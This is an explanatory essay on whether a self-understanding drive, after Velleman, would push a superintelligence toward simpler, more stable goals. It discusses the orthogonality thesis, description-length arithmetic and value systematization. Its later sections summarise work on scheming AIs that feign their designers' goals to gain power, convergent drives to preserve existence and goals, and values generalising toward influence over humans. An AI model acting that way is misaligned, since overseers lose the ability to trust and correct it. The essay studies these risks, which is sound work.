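# Would a superintelligence that seeks to understand itself favor simple, coherent and predictable goals?

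## Background: acting so as to make sense to oneself, and the independence of intelligence and goals

The philosophy of action studies what distinguishes a person's actions from things that merely happen in her or to her. The philosopher J. David Velleman holds that a person acts when she does what makes sense to her, moved by a drive toward self-understanding. The orthogonality thesis, well known in writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Writers in the two fields seldom cite each other, and neither field has settled how a drive to make sense to itself would affect the goals of a superintelligence, a machine whose powers of reasoning far exceed any human's.

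### The good cry

Suppose you are crying uncontrollably, and then you get hold of yourself and settle down to have a good cry. In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) takes this change to be the difference between mere behavior and action. The example opens his book *How We Get Along* (2009), which compares people dealing with one another to improvising actors who play themselves.

At first your crying only manifests your hurt. You may not notice that you are crying, and whether you cry is not up to you. Then you become aware of your grief, and crying seems to be what it makes sense to do. You continue, now with that understanding. Velleman adds a counterfactual to show that the understanding helps keep you crying. If you had been unable to think of anything to cry about, you would have asked yourself why you were crying, and the tears would have tapered off.

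Two motives are therefore at work in the good cry. Grief is the primary one, and it causes the tears. The drive toward self-understanding is a second-order motive, meaning that it affects how you act on your other motives. It can reinforce or oppose grief, but it can't give you something to cry about. Velleman argues more generally that an agent won't do something just because it would make sense, and also needs a motive for doing it. A creature with only this drive would have nothing to do, so a superintelligence with the drive would still have to get its first goals from somewhere else.

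Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, borrows the phrase "making sense" from theoretical reasoning, where a thing makes sense to someone who can explain it. An action makes sense to an agent who can explain it by her motives and circumstances. This differs from the ordinary meaning, on which what it makes sense to do is whatever one has good reason to do. On that meaning, the theory would amount to saying only that people have reason to do what they have reason to do. Velleman gives the example of one of his critics, Jonathan Dancy, shopping for shoes. Dancy's knowledge that he does not need new shoes counts against the purchase by making it harder for him to understand why he is shopping for them.

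Intelligibility in this sense is the degree to which an agent can explain and anticipate its own behavior from what it believes about itself. An agent can find its actions intelligible without approving of them. A man who knows that he is spiteful, for example, may easily understand his spiteful acts. An action can also be intelligible without being useful. Velleman points out that someone who whistles because he is happy can explain his whistling without citing any purpose for it.

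Velleman argues that people's desire to understand their own conduct influences how they act. Katsafanas (2018) reconstructs his argument in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*. It starts from the observation that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. Velleman's explanation is that they want this knowledge and secure it in advance. A man who would like some coffee expects himself to walk to the kitchen and pour a cup. He would understand himself if he did that, but not if he poured the pot down the sink, so his desire to know what he is doing inclines him to pour the cup. His expectation thus helps to make itself true. In Velleman's formulation, an agent makes sure that he knows what he is doing by not doing anything until he knows that he is going to do it.

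When an agent's conduct doesn't match its self-image, it can thus either revise its belief about itself, as any observer would, or change its conduct. Because it can change its conduct, the drive can influence its behavior. One might therefore also wonder whether the drive influences its goals, but that is a further inference and not part of the coffee example.

Not everyone agrees that people have a drive to make sense to themselves. In his review of *How We Get Along*, Hazlett (2009) gives the example of eating a bagel because he is hungry. His eating makes sense, but he denies that he is trying to do something that makes sense, and says that adding this motive is adding "one thought too many." Velleman's answer is that the process is largely unconscious. He cites experiments on cognitive dissonance, in which people come to believe what researchers have induced them to assert, or to want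 what researchers have induced them to choose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* notes that these people don't know they are adjusting themselves and are perturbed to hear of it. This seems odd if the adjustment comes from a desire to understand oneself. The experiments do support a tendency toward self-consistency, but that is weaker than the drive Velleman wants them to support. The dispute matters less for a hypothetical machine, because one can simply suppose that the machine has the drive and ask what follows.

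### What makes an aim constitutive

Velleman holds that this drive is essential to action, because intelligibility is action's constitutive aim. On Katsafanas's definition, a type of activity or attitude has a constitutive aim if every instance of the type has that aim, and if having the aim is part of what makes something an instance of the type. Games are the easiest examples. In Velleman's example, people kicking a ball around a field are playing soccer only if they are trying to get it into the net more often than their opponents. They may also want exercise or company, but if they stop trying to score, they are no longer playing soccer.

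He relies most on the comparison with belief. Philosophers often say that belief has an aim, traditionally truth, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* notes that knowledge has been a rival candidate since the late 1990s. Shah and Velleman (2005) observe in *Doxastic Deliberation* that believing that it is raining, assuming it for the sake of argument and imagining it are all ways of regarding it as true. Belief differs in being answerable to the truth. Someone who looks out at a dry street should stop believing that it is raining, but can go on imagining it. A belief may be false, or even systematically biased, and still be a belief, as long as mechanisms that tend to make it true keep some influence over it.

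Velleman argues that action aims at intelligibility as belief aims at truth. Someone's movements count as action only if they aim at intelligibility, in addition to whatever else he is after, and the action can then succeed or fail by that standard. On his account, a sensible agent does things only if they make sense. He does not try to do as many intelligible things as he can, or to be as intelligible as possible, just as a sensible believer does not try to accumulate truths.

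Velleman also thinks that nobody can step back from this drive and assess it from outside, because a person can't reflect unless the drive is already operating. Someone who asks himself whether to go on being an agent is already thinking about what to do, and so is already trying to make sense. Velleman allows that a person can still give up agency in a last exercise of it, by taking drugs, or just by dozing off. A machine that could rewrite its own code would presumably have a more precise way to give up agency, and the argument doesn't show that it would never do so.

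Even if action requires the drive, a superintelligence could lack it. Such a machine would not act in Velleman's sense of the word, but it could still build factories and defeat its opponents. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar point about definitions of intelligence that require reasonable ends: if a system can build structures around stars, it hardly matters whether its ends satisfy somebody's definition. How we define "action" or "intelligence" does not affect what a machine will do. We must therefore introduce the drive as an assumption about how the machine works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Velleman's later writings allow the drive to be a structural feature of a cognitive system rather than another desire within it, and a machine could at least in principle have such a feature.

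Velleman wrote about human agents. His examples are people who weep, whistle and laugh at jokes, and his evidence comes from experiments on people. Applying his theory to a superintelligence is an inference.

### The orthogonality thesis and its three readings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely, and maximizing the number of paperclips.

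Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a deliberately narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom need not disagree, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire also supports the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if beliefs alone could motivate action, the thesis would hold as long as an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override that motivation.

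Bostrom admits some weak constraints on which goals can accompany which levels of intelligence. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid is possible, but it may not stay intelligent for long. If a drive toward self-understanding gradually removed certain goals, it would similarly limit which combinations last, though Bostrom does not discuss it.

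People use the thesis to make claims of different strengths. The weakest is that, for almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible. Bostrom makes this kind of claim in a footnote, where he says that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible. He denies that it would therefore be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. Arbital's weak form of the thesis is likewise only that such an agent exists in the space of possible designs. This claim would still be true if some particular architecture were unsuited to some particular goal.

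Arbital's strong form of the thesis is that an agent pursuing a goal for its own sake faces no difficulty beyond those in the goal itself. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but making paperclips is not one of them. In Arbital's example, aliens pay us a fortune for every paperclip we make, and we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake needs only the same competence. It need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to facts about itself. According to Arbital, the claim would be false if a paperclip maximizer could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless the goal was, or if it had some special difficulty in making sure that it went on pursuing paperclips. A drive toward self-understanding might create a difficulty like that, but it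 could refute the strong form only if a highly intelligent agent could not do without the drive. Otherwise designers could leave it out, and a paperclip maximizer without that difficulty would still be possible.

On the third reading, which is about likelihood, we can infer little about a system's probable goals from how intelligent it is. This is an empirical claim about the systems people will build, and it does not follow from the other two readings. A French novelist once wrote a whole novel without the letter e, which shows that such novels are possible but not how common they are. The name of the thesis can suggest the likelihood reading, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Bostrom himself remarks that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. Any influence of self-understanding on goals would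 bear most directly on this third reading, and the possibility claim could still be true.

Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include staying in existence and keeping one's present final goals.

Velleman's drive is not an intermediate goal of this kind. A paperclip maximizer without the drive would study itself only when this helped it make paperclips. An agent with the drive would be averse to conduct it could not understand, even when understanding that conduct would not help it make more paperclips.

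### The question as a conditional

If a superintelligence had a drive to understand itself, how would that drive affect its final goals? This question does not assume that anyone will build such a system. It is also easy to confuse with the separate question of whether the drive would allow any final goal.

If a machine wants paperclips and knows that it wants them, then producing them makes sense to it. If its desire for paperclips plays the role that grief plays in the example of the good cry, its drive to make sense to itself will reinforce what it was already disposed to do. So on a straightforward application of Velleman's account, the drive permits the paperclip goal, and it is hard to see why it would not permit many other strange goals in the same way.

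That leaves open whether the drive would tend to change a machine's goals over time. A machine may be able to hold a goal today and still be more likely to end up with a different one after long learning and self-modification. Velleman's work on people gives this idea some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that the wish to understand ourselves changes us deeply over time. We simplify the types of person we recognize, and gradually become agents whom a roughly Kantian morality fits fairly well, because such agents are easier to understand. This happens among people who share a way of life, and we cannot assume that it would happen to a solitary machine. Still, if Velleman is right about people, a motive that can only reinforce or oppose other motives on each occasion may reshape them in the long run. The obvious candidates for what a superintelligence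 would favor are goals that are simple, coherent, stable and easy for it to predict.

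## What the drive demands, and four properties it might favor

A drive to make sense to oneself might only stop an agent from doing things it can't explain, or it might lead the agent to seek the most explicable life it could live. Velleman had to say which he meant when the philosopher Phil Clark objected that Velleman's theory of action didn't support the general drive he needed.

### Clark's objection and Velleman's reply

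*Special Issue VII* of the journal *Abstracta* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014) discusses Velleman's *How We Get Along*. Clark's paper is about what Velleman calls his Kantian strategy. Velleman accepts that something can be a reason for someone to act only if it engages a motive she has, or one she could reach from the motives she has. Since motives vary from person to person, reasons would seem to vary too. Velleman hopes to avoid this by finding one motive that every agent must have, the drive toward self-understanding. A reason that rested on this motive alone would be a reason for every agent.

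Clark grants, for the sake of argument, that every action aims at making sense, but he denies that all agents must therefore share a motive. He compares action to searching. Someone searching for her keys wants to find her keys, and someone searching for your dog wants to find your dog, but it doesn't follow that everyone who searches has a general desire to locate objects. A person with that desire might set out to find the world's largest frying pan just to have located something. People occasionally do this, in egg hunts for example, but a person could search for things all her life without any such desire. Clark thinks action may be similar. When he makes shrimp Alfredo, he is trying to understand what he is doing about shrimp Alfredo. He may also be sighing as he cooks, without noticing it, but he isn't cooking to make sense of his sighs.

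In his reply, Velleman insists that agents do share a general aim, which is to do any given action only if they understand doing it. This differs from aiming to do as many intelligible things as possible. The condition is part of the aim itself, so an agent has the aim as soon as the question arises whether to do something. She can satisfy it by doing what she understands or by not doing what she doesn't understand. By contrast, someone still wondering whether to look for her keys may not yet aim to find them. As in the good cry, the agent also needs some other motive for what she does, just as a believer needs some reason to hold an opinion on a topic beyond the aim of believing only what is true.

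Velleman also argues that the aim must be general. Before Clark settles on shrimp Alfredo, he has to choose between that and other dinners. An aim that concerned only shrimp Alfredo couldn't help him choose. According to Velleman, someone who decides between alternatives aims to do whichever makes more sense.

The disagreement between Clark and Velleman affects what we should expect of a machine, though neither philosopher was thinking about machines. A machine with only the particular aims that Clark describes might understand its paperclip-making and, separately, its stamp-collecting, without ever considering whether the two fit together. Velleman's general aim applies to everything the machine does, so it at least provides a standard for weighing the two projects against each other.

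### A filter or a ranking

Velleman's "only if" aim is a conditional aim. It rules out actions but doesn't rank lives by how intelligible they are. A maximized aim, to be as intelligible as possible, could rank whole lives and the goals that shape them by how easy they are to understand.

Suppose a machine could spend the next century running a hospital, copying one file over and over, or moving its arms at random. It could explain and predict 90 percent of what it would do in the hospital, all of the copying, and almost none of the random movement. With a conditional aim, the machine would rule out the random movement and let its other motives decide between the hospital and the file, whereas with a maximized aim it would choose the file.

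Velleman compares self-understanding to efficiency, in a passage that Clark quotes. We can pursue efficiency only while pursuing something else. A surgeon who wants to work efficiently does not switch to stamping envelopes just because it involves less waste. If the drive toward self-understanding is like this, it has only a weak effect on which goals a machine favors. It would count against a goal only if pursuing that goal required conduct the machine couldn't explain, and a machine that knows its goal can usually explain what it does to achieve it.

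Velleman's phrase "whichever one made more sense" complicates the picture because it implies a ranking of the options at a single choice. Ward (2019) goes further in *Moving Stories*, saying that on Velleman's account practical reasoning aims at the ideal of being as intelligible to oneself as possible. Few people would recognize this ideal as their own, and it may be impossible to attain, but Ward doesn't think either point counts against it. He gives the example of poker, where he doesn't know the statistical rules of optimal betting and will never come close to following them, but we can still judge his play by them.

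We can reconcile this with the reply to Clark if the ranking applies to ways of acting on the motives an agent already has. If the hospital machine wants its patients to recover, treating them makes more sense to it than copying a file. Copying the file would baffle it, even if the copying were easy to predict. A ranking that starts from the machine's existing motives will mostly favor acting on them.

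The ranking would matter more if the machine could choose its motives. Velleman considers a human case in *How We Get Along*, someone whose laziness conflicts with other things she cares about. Without her laziness, her life would be simpler and therefore easier for her to understand. But she may be in what he calls a "rational dead end," because the effort to reform wouldn't make sense for someone as lazy as she is now. A maximized aim would still rank the simpler life above her present one, but an aim that only compares the steps open to her now may never lead her to it.

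A machine that could delete a motive almost instantly would run into fewer dead ends of this kind. If Velleman is right that the drive never acts alone, the machine would still need some other motive for the deletion. The lazy person has one because her laziness gets in the way of her other ends, but a machine whose motives didn't conflict might not have one.

### Velleman on becoming simpler

Velleman's other, scattered remarks on simplification point in a similar direction. In *Theory*, the sixth chapter of the same book, Velleman (2009) holds that we reason practically in the long run by trying out "clearer, more coherent, and yet more ingenuous" ways of living. He also thinks people make a shared way of life more intelligible by developing shared evaluative responses to recognizable kinds of thing, without unnecessary exceptions. For example, laughing at one kind of joke and wincing at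 another is easier to understand than having a separate reaction to each joke.

His earlier book *Practical Reflection* (1989) describes a man who thinks of himself as a consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results. Because he sees himself this way, it makes no sense for him to consider reasons of any other kind, so he disregards them. Velleman (2020) makes a related claim in *Self to Self*, that self-images are partly self-fulfilling. Thinking of yourself as aspiring to cure cancer can help make you aspire to cure it. This connects self-understanding to goals more directly than anything in the reply to Clark, because an aspiration to cure cancer is a goal.

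But the word "ingenuous" in Velleman's formula means that a simple self-portrait must also be honest. An agent whose self-portrait left out half of its motives would be continually surprised by its own conduct. Hazlett reports that Velleman doesn't always regard inconsistency and ambivalence as vices. Hazlett also reads the theory as favoring the conservation of a person's existing self-conception, since it never requires changes that wouldn't make sense given that self-conception. Someone with a complicated character could therefore have reason to keep it.

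These passages recommend removing conflicts and exceptions that make a life hard to follow, but none recommends choosing final goals for their simplicity. Velleman also denies that any formula could tell people how to remove them. What it makes sense to do depends on what it makes sense to value, which can in turn depend on what one would go on to do, so people have to proceed by trial and error. A superintelligence could run many more trials than we can. But if actions and values support each other in this way, several very different combinations may each be intelligible to an agent living by them, and a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily settle on the simplest.

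### The agent that sits still

The maximized aim might have an embarrassing implication, which is that a superintelligence that wanted to be as intelligible as possible should close its factories and do nothing. A machine that sat still forever could foresee everything it would ever do, and it would have almost nothing to explain.

A machine that seeks to understand itself should not sit still as long as it wants paperclips. A man who poured his coffee down the sink every morning might come to expect it and still have no idea why he did it. In the same way, the machine might expect itself to sit still without understanding why. But it could first replace its desire for paperclips with a desire to sit, and then sitting would make sense.

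A conditional aim gives the machine no reason to perform this operation. It already understands why it makes paperclips, so its paperclip-making passes the test. If the machine has a maximized aim, it is hard to see what would stop it. But the drive would then be a goal in its own right, able to override the machine's other goals, and Velleman denies that it is such a goal. The sitting machine is therefore an objection to the maximized reading, but mostly not to Velleman's own view.

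A similar objection faces neuroscience theories on which brains act to minimize surprise, which is roughly how improbable their sensory input is according to their own model of the world. Critics ask why such a creature wouldn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, the best-known defender of such a theory, and two co-authors replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that how surprising a room is depends on who is in it. People expect to eat and move about, so starving in the dark would be a very improbable state for a person.

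This argument, like the one that a machine which wants paperclips would find sitting still puzzling, works only while the creature's expectations stay fixed. A machine that could rewrite its expectations could make the dark room the least surprising place to be.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber avoids the dark room differently. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposes rewarding a curious agent for getting better at compressing its observations. Suppose the agent needs 1,000 symbols to record the past week, then discovers a pattern that lets it record the same week in 700. Its reward is the difference, 300. In a dark room, the record is tiny from the start and can't get much shorter, so the agent soon gets no reward. It also gets none from watching static on a screen, which contains no pattern to discover. Such an agent looks for things it doesn't yet understand but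 could learn to.

Both theories are about understanding the world, so what they imply about self-understanding is an inference. A machine that minimized surprise about itself would prefer conduct it had already mastered, and perhaps simpler goals. A machine that sought progress in understanding itself would lose interest in any goal it fully understood, and might even adopt a more complicated one to have something left to discover. The second machine would work against both simplicity and stability. Velleman describes the drive as our general aim of understanding the world, applied to ourselves, which would fit either machine. His examples fit the first better, since his agents act as they expect to and don't look for puzzles in themselves.

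### Two ways of making sense

Whether a life makes sense also depends on the kind of understanding we want. Ward distinguishes two kinds of self-understanding in Velleman's work. In the causal-psychological kind, discussed so far, an agent explains an action by her motives and circumstances. In the narrative kind, she fits the action into a story.

Velleman thinks a story conveys understanding through a sequence of emotions. Its beginning arouses a feeling, its middle complicates it, and its end resolves it. The final emotion includes the earlier ones. Grief at a tragic ending, for example, is grief over hopes we have watched fail. At first, he offered narrative as a more appealing description of causal-psychological understanding, because people would rather think of themselves as the novelists of their own lives than as studying themselves like rats in a maze. He later decided that narrative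 and causal-psychological understanding are distinct and can compete.

They compete, for example, when a doctoral student who has finished everything but her dissertation loses interest in the subject and wants to earn a living. Those motives would easily explain her leaving. But Velleman observes that a project abandoned halfway brings no emotional resolution, "not even the resolution of disappointment." If she kept abandoning projects, she wouldn't know what those parts of her life had been about. So she would gain narrative understanding by finishing, even if leaving would serve her other interests better. Velleman uses this to explain the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. He gives a similar explanation of why people feel obliged to make something of a misfortune when they could leave it behind and look for something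 better.

In 2007, Velleman wrote that caring about narrative coherence is part of human rationality, and that someone who manages his life like a stock portfolio lacks a virtue. By 2009, he was treating this concern as at least partly optional. Ward thinks the change was a mistake, and argues that people build their causal-psychological understanding on narrative understanding.

A machine that understood itself causally could drop a half-built project when its motives changed, without being puzzled by its own behavior. But if it wanted its life to make a good story, it would be inclined to bring the project to some kind of ending. It would also be reluctant to stay inactive, because a life in which nothing happens gives an ending nothing to resolve. It might find making paperclips without limit unsatisfying, because that project would never end.

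A machine without emotions, however, couldn't follow a story in Velleman's sense. If Ward is right about people, such a machine might not be able to have anything like the human drive. Ward's argument is about how human beings come to reason, and it doesn't rule out designers producing the drive in some other way. But he isn't optimistic about current methods. He writes that telling an engineer to add a general motive to act reasonably is little more helpful than telling them to add an immaterial soul. Velleman himself uses a self-narrating robot named Gilbert as an example, so he doesn't restrict narrative to human beings by definition. Still, the causal-psychological kind is safer to assume in a superintelligence, because it requires only beliefs about one's motives and circumstances.

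### Simple, coherent, stable and self-predictable

A machine that wants to explain and predict its own behavior might favor goals with four properties. People tend to treat these properties as the same, partly because an orderly life seems to have all of them.

A goal is simple if it has a short description, measured in bits, relative to the concepts the agent already has. Goals are coherent if they fit together, which can mean that the agent's preferences are consistent, that a few principles unify its goals, or that its goals fit its history. Final goals are stable if they persist through learning, reflection and self-modification. An agent is self-predictable if it can foresee its own goals, its choices or their results, and it may foresee one of these without the others.

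The table applies these definitions to four imagined agents. One of them, a thermostat, is an agent with a goal only in a loose sense. The official has rules that cover every case and never conflict. The dice-roller rolls dice each morning to choose which of several unrelated goals to pursue that day.

| Agent | Simple? | Coherent? | Stable? | Self-predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, it holds one temperature | Yes, but trivially | Only until someone turns the dial | No, it has no beliefs about itself |
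| Paperclip maximizer | Yes, if it already has the concept of a paperclip | Yes, one goal governs everything it does | Probably, since losing the goal would mean fewer paperclips | It can foresee its goal, but often not its choices |
| Official with a thousand fixed rules | No | Her rules are consistent, but no principle unifies them | Yes | Yes, she can look up what she will do |
| Agent that rolls dice | Its procedure is simple, though a day's goal may not be | No, today's goal has nothing to do with yesterday's | No, only the procedure lasts | It can foresee only the odds |

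We can predict the thermostat very well, but it can't predict itself, so an agent can be predictable to others without being predictable to itself. The official shows that an agent can foresee its choices without having simple goals. The dice-roller shows that an agent can explain its behavior, which is one half of intelligibility, without being able to predict it, which is the other. Once the die has come up four, the dice-roller can explain exactly why it is spending the day as it is, though it couldn't have predicted this the night before.

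A conditional aim would be compatible with three of these agents. The paperclip maximizer, the official and the dice-roller all understand what they are doing by the time they do it, provided the dice-roller waits for the die to land. The thermostat has no self-understanding to aim at. A maximized aim would require ranking the three, and even the official and the paperclip maximizer are hard to rank. The official can foresee all of her choices but needs a thousand rules to explain them, while the paperclip maximizer can explain everything it does with a single goal but often can't say in advance what it will do. Velleman doesn't say how much foresight an agent should give up for a shorter explanation.

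## Simplicity: would self-understanding compress an agent's goals?

An agent that wants to understand itself might prefer simple goals because their descriptions are short and easier to grasp. But it also wants its description of itself to be accurate, and a short description may leave much of its conduct unexplained. Statisticians balance brevity against accuracy with a method called minimum description length. They add the bits needed to state a theory to the bits needed to record whatever the theory fails to predict, and prefer the theory with the smallest total.

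### The shortest accurate self-description

Suppose a machine decides whether to help with or refuse each request it receives. It looks back over its decisions and considers two goals that might explain them. Goal A is to help whoever asks. It takes 20 bits to state in the machine's concepts and predicts 90 percent of the decisions. Goal B is to help whoever asks except in a long list of circumstances. It takes 200 bits and predicts 99 percent.

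To account for every decision, the machine has to add a record of the exceptions. If goal A gets 10 decisions out of 100 wrong, those 10 could be spread over the 100 in about 17 trillion ways, and it takes about 44 bits to say which way is the right one. Over a long record, the cost settles at a fixed number of bits per decision. If p is the share of decisions that a goal predicts, the cost is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

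This comes to 0.469 bits per decision for goal A and 0.081 for goal B. After n decisions, the whole self-description takes 20 + 0.469n bits with goal A and 200 + 0.081n bits with goal B.

| Decisions observed | Total with goal A | Total with goal B | Better self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 bits | 208 bits | A |
| 464 | 238 bits | 238 bits | About equal |
| 1,000 | 489 bits | 281 bits | B |
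| 1,000,000 | About 469,000 bits | About 81,000 bits | B |

Goal B takes 180 more bits at the start but saves 0.388 bits on each decision, so it uses fewer bits overall after about 464 decisions. A machine that made a thousand decisions a second would reach that point in about half a second.

If the machine only observes itself, its wish for self-understanding doesn't lead it to a simple self-portrait. The more of its own conduct it has seen, the more detail the portrait should include. This fits Velleman's requirement that a self-portrait be "ingenuous" as well as clear.

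### Changing the conduct to fit the description

Velleman's agents observe themselves and also act to make their expectations true, as the man who wants coffee does when he walks to the kitchen. The machine could likewise decide to do whatever its self-description predicts. If it followed either goal exactly, it would have no exceptions to record. Its self-description would then take 20 bits with goal A and 200 bits with goal B, so the simpler goal would save it 180 bits in total, however many decisions it made.

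This is very little compared with what the machine gains by following any description exactly. Suppose it already describes itself by goal B and will make another million decisions. If it departs from goal B one time in a hundred, it will need about 81,000 bits to record the exceptions. It saves all of those bits if it always follows goal B. If it switches to goal A and always follows that instead, it saves another 180 bits, or about 0.2 percent more. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from doing what it expects itself to do, so the official with a thousand fixed rules has already made most of the gain open to her.

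Switching to goal A would also disrupt the machine's behavior more, because it would have to change about one decision in ten, compared with about one in a hundred for goal B. It presumably had motives for refusing those requests, and they would give it reason not to change. A machine with only a conditional aim has no reason to overrule those motives, since it understands what it is doing under either goal, so the 180 bits matter only to a machine with a maximized aim.

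In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), researchers gave neural networks a similar opportunity to make themselves easier to predict. They trained each network to perform a main task and to predict some of its own hidden activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A network can improve at this second task by predicting more skillfully or by making its activations easier to predict. The researchers hypothesized that the extra task would make the networks less complex. This hypothesis was about the complexity of the networks, not of their goals, and a network could find a simpler way to sort pictures while its goal stayed the same.

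### How little a simpler goal saves

For a mind of any size, 180 bits is trivial. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar estimate in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether training might produce AIs that only pretend to share their designers' goals in order to gain power later. One argument that it might is that many goals could motivate this pretense, so if training favors simple models, it can select the simplest of them. Carlsmith tried to estimate how much simplicity this would gain.

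He first estimated how much of a model's capacity a single concept uses. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. If at most 1 percent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, then honesty takes up at most about a million parameters. Leaving it out would free at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

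But a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway, if only to understand people, so the goal of honesty adds only the extra complexity of pursuing a concept the model already has. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that a goal could be a kind of pointer to the place where the model stores the concept it pursues. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, then 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest goal over an average one would save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He presents this as a rough guide to the size of the saving and expects the details to be tricky.

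He illustrates the point with pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may well be harder to learn about, but once you have learned about both, it isn't clear that pursuing pleasure takes up less of your brain. It might if your brain stored concepts in a database where simpler ones had shorter addresses. But even if pleasure were the 15th item and wabi-sabi the 125,355th, their addresses would take about 4 bits and 17 bits, a difference of only 13 bits.

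Carlsmith is writing about training, but his estimate also applies to a machine that simplifies its own goals. A superintelligence that understood its present goal would already have all the concepts in it. If it dropped the goal, it would still need those concepts to understand its past and the world around it, so it would save only the pointer to them.

Such small savings also make it hard to say which goal is simpler. Computer scientists often measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and this length depends on the programming language. They usually ignore the dependence, because a translator that lets a program in one language run in another adds only a fixed length. Carlsmith doubts that ignoring it is always safe. It isn't safe in our example, because a translator can easily be longer than 180 bits, so goal A could be shorter than goal B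 in one machine's concepts and longer in another's.

A weak pressure could still have a large effect if nothing opposed it. Carlsmith notes that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the model's history made no difference, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen because that was the simplest long-term goal available. He is skeptical of this prediction. It is even less plausible for a machine with Velleman's drive, which works by reinforcing or opposing motives the machine already has. If two goals attracted the machine equally, it might choose the one that was a few dozen bits simpler, but that difference wouldn't give it a new goal such as maximizing hydrogen.

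But counting bits may underestimate how much an agent would care about simplicity. When a physicist shows that two laws are cases of a single law, she shortens the textbook by perhaps a line, yet she feels she understands far more. An agent might get the same satisfaction from finding one value behind several of its values.

### Value systematization

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes such a process in *Value systematization* (2023), where an agent comes to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. He models this on the history of science, in which physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behavior as the result of traits that increase reproductive success.

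Scientists have to balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. Ngo thinks values involve a similar balance between simplicity and conservatism, meaning the preservation of one's existing values and goals. His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize welfare. A person might start out caring about honesty, fairness and kindness, and conclude that each matters only because it tends to make lives go better. She can then decide what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness, but she also has to accept conclusions that most people find repugnant. Ngo therefore thinks utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He adds that people have a strong urge to systematize their morals but hardly any to systematize their taste in food, and that AIs may systematize less than we do.

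His examples illustrate how systematization can lead to very different goals, depending on the values an AI starts with. An AI that valued appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections with people might come to see both as cases of gaining influence over humans. One that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence toward all agents.

Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. If an AI wants to acquire resources, but money is the only resource in its later training, it may end up wanting only money. The two processes can combine. Suppose an AI has ten values and brings nine of them under one principle. The tenth now looks disproportionately complicated, and the AI might lose it. Its values would then be simpler, even though it found no principle that explains the tenth.

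Most of the causes Ngo suggests for systematization come from training. Training tends to find simple solutions, and developers deliberately strengthen this tendency because it helps models handle new tasks. These causes would affect even a model with no interest in understanding itself. But one of his suggestions is close to Velleman's account. If developers rewarded an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it carried out a task, it might learn to favor intentions that it could describe and justify quickly and easily. Like the man who wants coffee, it would act to make its self-description true. But the AI would be describing itself to its trainers, and a superintelligence may easily understand much more about itself than an AI can explain to a person in two sentences.

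A commenter on *Value systematization* objects that a mind would have no reason to systematize its values of its own accord. If you care about X, Y and Z, and discover a simple value W that generates all three, you still care about them. You might use W as a rule of thumb when you are in a hurry, but you would check now and then that it still served X, Y and Z. You would replace them with W only if you also valued simplicity enough to override them. The commenter adds that this preference for simplicity can't be unlimited, because "the simplest values are no values, after all."

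An aim to maximize intelligibility would be the sort of extra value that the commenter thinks is missing. Taken to its limit, it would also have the same unwelcome result, since it led the machine in the previous section to replace its desire for paperclips with a desire to sit still. A conditional aim wouldn't supply the missing value, because an agent can understand itself perfectly well as someone who cares about X, Y and Z.

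Ngo replies that unsystematized values often don't determine what to do when they conflict. He thinks highly capable minds will probably have ways to notice and correct parts of their thinking that "don't make sense". Another commenter asks what he means by that, and why a mind couldn't just act on whichever value felt stronger at the moment, as people constantly do.

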